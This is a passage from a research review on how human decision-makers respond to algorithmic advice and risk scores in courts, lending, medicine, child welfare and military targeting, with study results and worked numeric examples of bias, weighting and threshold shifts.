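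| Own rating, in both cases with right advice | 63.2% | 35.1% |

Making their own judgment first protected people only until they saw the AI's wrong advice. In that group, 49 of 74 people gave a correct rating on their own, but only 32 did after seeing the AI's rating. That left 43.2% correct, compared with 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating outright, 15 of the 76 in the advice-first group and 10 of the 74 in the other. There were three possible ratings, so subtraction shows that 35 people in the advice-first group and 32 in the other chose "medium". Wrong advice mostly made people unsure about cases that the witnesses had made fairly clear. An audit that counted only full agreement with the AI would miss this effect, which could still matter to a prisoner whose rating rose from low to medium.

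The bottom row of the table shows a disadvantage of judging first. People who had not yet seen the right advice were much less likely to be correct in both of those cases. This disadvantage was smaller in the second experiment, which had 260 Spanish-speaking participants. They judged nine defendants, three of them with wrong advice, and gave ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Agudo and colleagues also removed the more ambiguous witness statements.

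| Witnesses pointed to | AI's advice | Average rating of guilt before seeing advice | Average rating after seeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocence | right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilt | right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Wrong advice moved ratings about 9.6 points away from the correct answer, while right advice moved them about 2.8 points towards it. Neither of the two differences for right advice was significant on its own. If these averages are accurate, seeing advice first would do more good than harm only if the advice was wrong in less than about 22% of cases. In the experiment, it was wrong in 33%. But right advice had little to add because participants could already tell the answer from the witnesses. It would probably help more in difficult cases, where an institution is most likely to want a tool.

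The second experiment confirmed that the protection from judging first did not last. Once people had seen the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first were correct in all three cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less, though they still did so sometimes. In Green and Chen's experiment on predicting how defendants would behave before trial, the most accurate group gave predictions both before and after seeing the algorithm's.

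The wording of the last step may explain some of the disagreement. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, people who had judged first ended by confirming or modifying the AI's rating. If the form ended with "Do you want to change your answer?", people would start from their own judgement and might keep more of it, including its mistakes. The dermatologists in Küper's study, who answered first and could then adjust their answer, corrected only 10% of their errors when the AI was right.

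Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. This would stop the first person from giving up a correct answer without review, but it needs more staff. If the person and the AI are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are unrelated, someone else would have to settle the 32% of cases where they disagree.

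### Evidence without a recommendation

A tool can also show evidence for and against different answers without recommending any of them. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this design with three kinds of recommendation and with no AI. They asked 290 adults in the UK to decide whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading. The AI's output, which GPT-4 had generated in advance, was 70% accurate. Each person did ten trials with feedback and ten without.

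Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, so Benk and Miller looked at the kinds of mistake people made. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they demand. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts and *F* is the share of false themes that they accept, then

sensitivity: *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

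threshold: *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means the person needs more evidence before saying a theme is present.

| What participants saw | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
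| A recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, without a recommendation | −0.09 |

The first three changes were statistically significant, but the last was not. All three kinds of recommendation therefore made people accept a theme on less evidence.

This can happen without a visible change in accuracy. Suppose a forensic analyst has a *d′* of 1 and a threshold of 0.50, and a new tool lowers her threshold by 0.34, the largest change in the experiment.

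| | Threshold of 0.50 | Threshold of 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted | 50% | 63% |
| False matches accepted | 16% | 25% |
| Correct overall if half the matches are true | 67% | 69% |
| Correct overall if a tenth are true | 81% | 73% |

The tool seems to make almost no difference in a test where half the matches are true. But in an office where only a tenth are true, a person using it would accept 13 more true matches and 86 more false ones per 1,000 cases, and each false one could implicate an innocent person.

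The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", is not necessarily worse. In their model, the threshold without AI was 1.16, well above the neutral value of zero, so people were already rejecting many real themes. The recommendations made them less cautious, but not careless. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common real themes are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. A doctor screening for a dangerous but treatable disease might welcome a lower threshold that would worry a forensic analyst.

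Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the threshold. All the participants were members of the public, so the experiment cannot show whether professionals would be equally affected. Thresholds also fell between the first ten trials and the last ten among people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not among those who saw only evidence or had no AI. A short test of a new tool could therefore underestimate the shift.

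The group that received an explanation had the largest change in threshold, so adding one did not protect people. Similarly, Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that image-based explanations in medicine did not undo the harm of a biased model. Such an image can show which part of a scan influenced the output, but the doctor still has to judge whether that influence was reasonable. If she was already unsure about the scan, a highlighted patch may just make the model's answer more convincing.

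When the recommendation was withheld, people's decision threshold did not change significantly, but they took longer to decide. Those who explored the evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, 68% longer than the 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, with no significant gain in overall accuracy.

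## How a score changes the weight given to other considerations

A tool that gives no recommendation can still change what people decide by putting a number on one consideration and leaving the others in words. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh a defendant's liberty, job and chance to prepare a defence against the danger that he will commit a crime. If the court gives her a score for that danger, she may give it more weight. This can happen even if the score is accurate and she feels free to disagree with it.

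Suppose she rates the risk *R* and the hardship of jail *H* from 0 to 100, gives risk a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and detains the defendant when

*w* × *R* > (1 − *w*) × *H*

A judge who gives risk and hardship a weight of 0.5 each would release a defendant with a risk of 40 and a hardship of 50, because the weighted values are 20 for risk and 25 for hardship. If seeing a score raises her weight on risk to 0.6 and lowers her weight on hardship to 0.4, the values become 24 and 20 and she jails him, although she has learned nothing new about him. A score could also lead her to jail him by correcting her estimate of his risk from 40 to 60 while both weights stayed at 0.5. Courts buy these tools to correct estimates, but someone who sees only her decisions can't tell whether the score changed her estimate or her weights.

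This problem can occur even when the judge knows that the score covers only risk. It is separate from omitted-payoff bias, in which the tool's target leaves out some of the judge's goals.

### Numbers beside words

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) provides the most general evidence, from 21 experiments on choices that involve a trade-off. In one, 1,000 people chose between a hotel with a better rating and one with a lower price. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of people chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

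Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation". They argue that people find numbers easier to compare, since they can subtract one from another, and so respond more to differences expressed as numbers. The effect was weaker when the numbers were hard to process and among people who felt less comfortable with numbers.

Another possible explanation is that people take a number as a sign that somebody considers the attribute important. A follow-up experiment about restaurants did not support this. Of the people who saw cost as a number, 72.4% considered it the more important attribute, compared with 76.4% of those who saw travel time as a number instead.

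A judge usually considers one defendant at a time. The effect also appeared when people saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it, so it doesn't seem to need two options side by side. But choosing a hotel is very different from jailing someone, and judges have training and legal rules that might protect them from the effect.

### Bail and loans with a risk score

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate a score's effect on what people believe from its effect on how they weigh different considerations. They recruited 2,140 people online. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the others considered government home-improvement loans, which exist partly to help people whom banks turn down. In each setting, only some participants saw a risk score,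 given as a percentage with no advice about what to do.

Three-quarters of the participants made decisions, and the rest only estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested, or that a borrower would default. Green and Chen used these estimates as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed about the same cases, because asking the decision-makers directly would have drawn their attention to risk.

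They then fitted a curve linking the perceived risk to the decision. If *p* is the chance of detention and *r* is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, the curves for bail are

without the score: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.74 + 0.60*r*

with the score: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.88 + 0.87*r*

The score made the curve for defendants steeper. If it had changed only people's beliefs, the curve would have stayed the same and defendants would have moved along it. For loans, the curve rose from −4.15 + 0.60*r* to −3.41 + 0.65*r*. The table, calculated from these equations, shows the effect on people with the same perceived risk.

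| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 62% | 24% | 46% |

The score made participants more lenient towards defendants below a perceived risk of about 42% and harsher towards those above it. In the loan setting, it made them harsher at every level of perceived risk.

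The loan score also improved people's predictions, mostly by lowering their estimates of default risk, which averaged 38.5% without the score and 24.3% with it. Yet participants refused 22.1% of applications without the score and 23.1% with it. In Green and Chen's simulations, better predictions alone would have cut refusals to 14.9%, but the change in weighting raised them to 23.2%.

In the bail setting, the change in weighting cut simulated detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, and it made decisions match defendants' later behavior more closely. But the racial gap in detention grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points, because Black defendants had higher perceived risks on average, so fewer of them were in the range where the score made people lenient.

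Green and Chen object that such a shift changes public policy without legislative debate. But nobody voted on the weights people use without a score either, and those weights may be worse. This is a fair reply for bail, where the results were mixed. It is weaker for the loans, because a government that bought the tool to lend more accurately would have ended up refusing people its own program was meant to help. Participants also seemed unaware of the change, since those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

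The experiment's weak point is that it uses the predictions of one group to stand in for the beliefs of another. Only the people who made predictions could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, so the people who made decisions may have paid less attention to the score. If many of them still thought an applicant had a 38% risk when the predictors had moved to 24%, they would refuse about as many loans as before without giving risk any more weight. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a different explanation, that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates. Their evidence for a change in weights is suggestive, but less direct than their equations imply.

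### Poor and affluent defendants

*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports an experiment with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one invented case about a man convicted of a drug offence and sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. The case described him as either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and it came with or without a risk assessment. Everything else was the same, including the risk level the assessment gave to the two men.

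*The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, Palo Alto University's summary of the paper, gives the probability of a jail or prison sentence in each of the four versions.

| Defendant | No risk information | Risk information | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 |

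Without the risk information, judges were more lenient to the poor man. With it, they were more lenient to the affluent one.

Skeem and colleagues think this happened because poverty can count for or against a defendant. A judge thinking about blame may see a hard life as a partial excuse for the crime, and see a well-paid technician as having no such excuse. A judge thinking about the future may expect the poor man to offend again because he has less to go back to. A risk assessment shifts her attention from blame to the chance of another crime.

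A change in weights could produce the reversal. Suppose a judge rates the poor man 5 out of 10 for blame and 7 for risk, and the affluent man 7 for blame and 5 for risk. If blame makes up 70% of her decision and risk 30%, the poor man scores 5.6 (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 7) and the affluent man 6.4. If the risk assessment leads her to reverse the weights, the scores swap, even though her ratings of each man haven't changed.

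But the judge's opinion of the risk may well have changed. Skeem and colleagues suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to find the same risk level more alarming when the defendant was poor. The experiment can't separate this change in perceived risk from a change in weights because nobody asked the judges to estimate risk. Green and Chen designed their experiment partly to fill this gap.

The four percentages are also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 85 judges, and the 13.7-point gap without risk information has a standard error of about 7.6 points. Chance could produce a gap that large. The evidence for the overall reversal is stronger, because the gap changed by 30.5 points, with a standard error of about 11.

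The case was also unusually open to influence because the researchers chose an offence for which either probation or prison was reasonable, and a defendant of moderate to high risk. They expect weaker effects in a real courtroom, where judges have more material and meet the people involved. A score near the middle of the scale may also matter less. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts that caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

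### Sentencing in Virginia

The effects have been smaller in real courts. *Man and machine*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when judges in Virginia began to receive risk scores for people convicted of felonies. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges responded by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. This pattern resembles the steeper curve in Green and Chen's bail experiment. It could mean that judges gave more weight to risk, but it could equally mean that they had learned which defendants were risky.

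The state had explicitly told judges that the scores were meant to lower the prison population, according to the summary of a talk by Stevenson in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). Incarceration had no net fall, and the researchers detected no gain in public safety. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, so any effect the scores had on judges' priorities probably faded.

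The treatment of young defendants can be compared with the poverty experiment because youth, like poverty, raises the predicted risk of reoffending but can lower the blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed the algorithm fully, the largest change would have been a higher relative incarceration rate for defendants under 23. Judges were therefore more lenient with young people than the tool implied, so the score had not completely stopped them from considering blame, which it does not measure.

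Perhaps youth kept its weight because judges openly treat it as a reason for mercy, while poverty affects them more as an unexamined impression. That is a guess, and the two studies differ in many other ways. But it suggests that a score may reduce the weight of vague considerations more than that of considerations a judge could name.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Virginia study compares sentencing before and after a change in the system, so other changes could have affected the results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses age and about eight facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula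 turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout of them only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's work and family.

In the first 1,891 cases, the printout barely changed how often defendants had to pay. But a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), includes counts that show differences hidden by the average.

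| Cases in which the judge required cash bail | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recommended release on a promise | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| The tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

Judges became slightly more lenient towards people the tool rated safe and noticeably harsher towards people it rated risky, and these changes nearly cancelled out. Decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when judges could see it, with a standard error of 2.0, so the effect is probably real. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges misclassified defendants at the same rate with or without the recommendation, so it didn't make their decisions more accurate.

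Green and Chen's bail experiment would predict this pattern, and the changes are similar in size. The pattern would also appear if judges had simply deferred to the recommendation in some cases, or used the scores to revise their estimates. The trial can't separate these explanations, but it does show that together they moved decisions by only a few points in one group and about eight in the other.

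Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences between defendants, but some suggestive evidence of an effect on differences between men and women. Release on a promise rose from 79.1% to 83.8% of women and fell from 73.6% to 71.8% of men. The tool does not use sex as an input, so if the difference is real, judges must have read the same kind of score differently for men and women, as they may have done for rich and poor defendants in the sentencing experiment. But the data included only 400 women, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

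The trial may understate how much a score changes a judge's priorities. It randomised cases, not judges, so a judge who came to think more about risk after reading hundreds of printouts would probably also do so in cases without one. Decisions in both groups would then shift together, and comparing them would not reveal the change. The results of such a trial also depend on how readily judges respond to a score, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Wisconsin data to simulate judges who differ in this.

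The small effect may also have a more reassuring explanation. Wisconsin law already required judges to consider the risks of missed court dates and new crimes in every case, along with other factors such as ties to the community. Green and Chen suggest that a score may only amplify a concern with risk where people already have one, as in bail decisions, but introduce it where they don't, as in decisions about loans to poor homeowners. If so, courts may be among the places where a risk score changes priorities least, and it could change them more in welfare offices.

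A better test would measure the considerations that the score leaves out and check whether judges give them less weight when the score is visible. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, and includes the text of police affidavits in its statistical model. Such data could show, for example, whether a sympathetic fact in the affidavit helps a defendant less when the judge also sees a high score.

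### Choosing the signs of a target

Military targeting tools raise the same concern with much more at stake. Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The second rule requires weighing harm against advantage, which have no common unit, and a tool may put numbers on parts of both.

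Before anyone weighs a tool's score against other considerations, its designers have to decide which observable signs mark a person or place as a target. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the example of a tool that associates the enemy with groups of young men carrying weapons. Such a tool could flag men who are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration. Choosing these signs is hardest in civil wars, where fighters may not wear recognisable uniforms.

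Another example in the report is a tool that estimates how many civilians are present from phone activity. Suppose it detects 40 active phones near a building and assumes that 80% of people carry one, as they do in the capital. It reports 50 civilians. If only 20% of people in this poor district have a phone, the true number is 200. Counting the phones more accurately would not help, because the error comes from using phones as a proxy for people. A local analyst may mention that few families there own phones, but the commander then has to weigh that unquantified remark against a numerical estimate.

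Bode and Bhila argue on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that debates about military AI focus too much on biased data. They point out that the labels for terrorist suspects can contain stereotypes, such as the assumption that a devout Muslim is an extremist. They also describe a feedback loop in which a tool keeps flagging people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood, and its output then strengthens the association.

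The argument closest to the one about bail scores comes from *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They write that decision-support tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm, and then a set of options for striking one. The person formally makes the decision, but the tool has already determined which targets she compares and by what measures. They note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such tools. They recommend that a named individual be accountable for each engagement and that operators review every proposed target at each stage.

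If quantifying something makes it count for more, a clear estimate of civilian deaths could make officers more cautious about attacking than a verbal warning would. Numbers are most dangerous when the tool gives one for the target's value but only a vague label for the people nearby, or when its estimate of civilian deaths is precise but wrong.

None of the three publications reports a controlled experiment on military users. SIPRI's analysis draws on existing literature, five interviews and a February 2025 workshop with 15 experts, while Bode and Bhila offer an argument with examples. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which language models favoured escalation in simulated nuclear crises, but that research does not show how officers respond to the models. The evidence for a shift in officers' priorities is therefore indirect, and comes from studies of people choosing hotels, refusing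 loans and sentencing fictional defendants.

Researchers could test this with a simple experiment. They could show officers the same invented strike, give either the military advantage or the expected civilian harm in numbers and describe the other in words, then compare how many approve it in each case.

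## Whether people correct for what the tool leaves out

The usual defence of an incomplete tool is that the person making the final decision can supply what it lacks. Suppose a hospital's risk score has no field for confusion, and a confused patient scores 12%. His doctor can correct for this only if she notices the confusion, knows the score ignores it, and raises her estimate by about the right amount. If she thinks the score already includes confusion, she won't adjust the 12%. If the score did include it and she didn't know, she would count the confusion twice.

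Even doctors who managed each of the three steps 80% of the time would correct the score for only about half of confused patients (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), assuming success at each step is independent of the others.

### What emergency doctors know beyond the score

It is hard to tell whether experts have useful information the tool lacks, because they can have it and still be less accurate overall. A doctor may notice a warning sign that no form records but weigh everything else so crudely that a simple score is more accurate than she is. Comparing her accuracy with the score's would wrongly suggest that she had nothing to add.

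Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that avoids this problem. The researcher pairs patients whose recorded inputs are identical or nearly identical, then repeatedly swaps the doctor's decisions at random within the pairs. If the doctor used only the recorded inputs, the swapped decisions should fit the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions fit better than almost all the swapped versions, the doctor was probably using other information.

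For example, suppose the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home in each of ten pairs, and only one patient in each pair turned out to need hospital care. If she had no private information, she would have only about a 1% chance (11/1,024) of admitting the right patient in at least nine pairs.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine inputs to identify those who will need hospital treatment. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions, but the test gave strong evidence that those decisions reflected information outside the nine inputs.

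A second paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), looked for which patients this information helps with. The 2,893 patients had 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, so most groups with identical inputs were too small to analyse separately. The researchers grouped patients by total score instead, and at most scores doctors' decisions still predicted who would come to harm. These included the scores just above and below the recommended threshold for admission, where a doctor's extra knowledge is most likely to change what happens.

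The outcomes may depend partly on the admission decisions, since a hospital watches the patients it admits more closely than those it sends home. Alur and colleagues acknowledge a possible problem of this kind. Their data also come from ordinary practice, not from a comparison of doctors with and without a score, so the data can't show how much private information doctors still use after seeing a tool's estimate.

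### Averaging at a fixed weight

A person who knows nothing the tool lacks should usually stay close to a good tool's estimate, and a person who knows something important should move away from it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to do neither. They take an average of the tool's estimate and their own:

final estimate = *w* × tool's estimate + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

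People give a tool's advice nearly the same weight from case to case, whether or not they have valuable private information. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice weighting. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and this habit increased their errors by 20% to 61%.

The clinic with 1,000 patients shows how the errors arise. Its tool scores patients by group and omits a second trait. Suppose a clinician knows only whether a patient has that second trait. Of the 350 patients who have it, 130 would have a heart attack without treatment, so she estimates their risk at 37.1%. She estimates the risk for the other 650 at 6.9%, since 45 of them would have one. The table shows the result of combining her estimates with the tool's.

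| Group and second trait | True risk | Tool | Clinician alone | 70% weight on the tool | Equal weights | Tool's score adjusted for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, present | 40% | 25% | 37.1% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 48.1% |
| A, absent | 10% | 25% | 6.9% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 10.5% |
| B, present | 30% | 10% | 37.1% | 18.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| B, absent | 5% | 10% | 6.9% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 3.8% |

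If the clinician puts 70% of the weight on the tool, she estimates the risk for group B patients who have the trait at 18.1%. Their true risk is 30%, but her estimate is below the clinic's 20% threshold, so she leaves all 100 of them untreated. She used the fact that the tool lacked to raise her estimate, but not by enough. With equal weights, her estimate is 23.6% and she treats them.

The tipping point is a weight of about 63%. Time pressure alone might push a clinician past it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

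At this threshold, the clinician would have made the right decision for every patient by ignoring the tool. But if the clinic treated anyone with a risk above 9%, she would need the tool to separate patients without the trait in group A, whose risk is 10%, from those in group B, whose risk is 5%. On her own, she estimates the risk at 6.9% for both.

No fixed weighting of the tool's and the clinician's estimates is accurate for every patient. For group A patients with the trait, the true risk is 40%, but the tool estimates 25% and the clinician 37.1%, and a weighted average of the two cannot exceed 37.1%. Each estimate reflects a different warning sign, so each understates the risk for a patient who has both.

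A fixed weight also does harm, though less, when the clinician has no private information. If she hasn't checked for the trait, her best estimate for any patient without the tool is the clinic's average of 17.5%, and she should adopt the tool's score. If she gives the tool only 70% of the weight, its correct averages of 25% and 10% become 22.8% and 12.3%.

### Asking for an adjustment

The last column of the table uses a different method. The clinician starts from the tool's score and changes it only for what the tool lacks. The second trait is present in 74% of patients who would have a heart attack and 27% of those who wouldn't, so finding it multiplies the odds by about 2.8. The tool's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.31, which is a risk of 23.6%. (That this equals the result of equal weights is a coincidence.)

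The method is more accurate than equal weights for three of the four kinds of patient and equally accurate for the fourth. It still overstates the risk of group A patients with the trait. The trait is more common in group A, so the tool's score of 25% already reflects some of the trait's effect, and the clinician counts that part again.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking experts how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that they have and it doesn't use. Organisations usually ask experts for their own forecast instead and feed that into the algorithm. The paper proves, in simplified models, that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. To give a full forecast, experts have to reassess everything the algorithm has already processed, and they can make a mistake in any part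 of that reassessment.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. Showing people which variables the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them, reduced their errors by 25%. This helps with the second of the doctor's three steps, since people can't adjust for an omission they don't know about. In another experiment, they steered people towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, instead of averaging, which reduced errors by 34%.

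These small changes to a screen produced large gains, but the participants were predicting sales. A clinician who follows the same advice also has to know how much the missing fact matters, and few doctors could say offhand that confusion multiplies the odds of an infection by two rather than five.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Software that reads X-rays usually has only the image, while a radiologist can also read the patient's history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI system's predictions, some with the clinical history, and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew that the AI used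 only the image.

They gave each abnormality a probability, and the researchers measured how far that probability was from the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Definitive tests don't exist for most of these conditions, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the specialists.

The clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists'. The AI's predictions brought no significant improvement on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, so they hadn't ignored them. The history helped about as much with the AI's predictions as without them, so there is no sign that the AI led radiologists to discard their private information, but they had trouble combining it with the predictions.

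The average also hid opposite effects. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and it made radiologists worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their estimates:

ln(final odds) = 0.26 × ln(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × ln(own odds)

The "AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction alone would multiply the odds of disease. Someone who combined it perfectly with her own reading would give each a weight of 1, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that her reading didn't already include. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

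Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, the AI puts this patient at 30%, and the radiologist's own estimate is 40%. By itself, the AI's 30% multiplies the 10% base-rate odds by about 3.9, and the formula moves the radiologist from 40% to 50%. But she has already seen the shadow that raised the AI's figure above 10%. If shadows that she rates at 40% and the AI rates at 30% usually turn out to be harmless, she should have lowered her estimate.

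Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by comparing the AI's evidence taken alone with what it really added to the radiologist's own reading.

| AI's evidence taken alone, compared with what it added | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists when the AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | −0.095 (better) |
| Same direction, but stronger | 52.4% | +0.032 (worse) |
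| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 (worse) |

The three effects, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The radiologists may even have benefited from underusing the AI, because giving it more weight without allowing for the overlap would have moved them further in the wrong direction in the last group. Telling such users to trust the tool more could therefore make their conclusions less accurate.

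Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion using a theoretical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In the model, the effect of AI help depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows, so a very accurate tool can be of little use to someone who has already noticed the same things. People may also combine the AI's information with their own imperfectly.

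Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists behaved, it would be best to divide cases between radiologists and the AI. For one common abnormality, the AI should decide nearly every case alone if a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100. If it cost far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help.

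These results come from an image classifier published in 2019, and the radiologists had practised with only fifty examples. Months of feedback might teach them when to adjust their assessments and by how much. Results also varied between radiologists, and 48% of them did better on average with the AI.

### The Allegheny hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have information that their screening tool doesn't use. When someone phones the county's child-protection hotline, a worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, the worker has had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts later removal into foster care. The tool uses administrative records about the children and adults connected with the report, such as earlier child-welfare cases, jail stays and use of public mental health services. It doesn't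 use what the caller said, so only the worker can take into account, for example, a neighbour's report that a toddler was alone all night.

For a time, a technical fault caused some inputs to be miscalculated, so workers saw scores that were higher or lower than they should have been. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

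This is one of the more encouraging results on human review, and it comes from real decisions. But the workers had advantages that many users lack. They had long practice at making these decisions without a score, and they could look up many of the same records themselves. A worker who had just read about three earlier investigations could see that a score of 4 was odd. It is probably easier to notice that a tool has mishandled a known fact than to allow for a fact it never uses.

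Interviews suggest that people try to allow for facts a tool leaves out. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that workers' reliance on a decision-support tool depended on what they knew about a family beyond the records and on their beliefs about what the tool could and couldn't do. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the workers also described pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool.

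### The dispute over racial disparity

Whether the workers' corrections made the Allegheny system fairer is more controversial. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and that workers reduced it to 9%. Workers told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

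County officials objected to the research, according to the Associated Press, calling it hypothetical and pointing out that workers could always override the tool. They had a point, because the county never let the tool decide alone. To estimate what would have happened if it had, researchers must choose a score above which a case would be investigated, and that choice can greatly change the estimate. Suppose 50% of Black children and 30% of white children score above 15, while 75% and 65% score above 10. The tool's racial gap would be 20 percentage points with a cut-off of 15 and 10 points with a cut-off of 10. If the gap in workers' actual decisions were 10 points, they would appear to have halved the tool's gap under the first cut-off and left it unchanged under the second.

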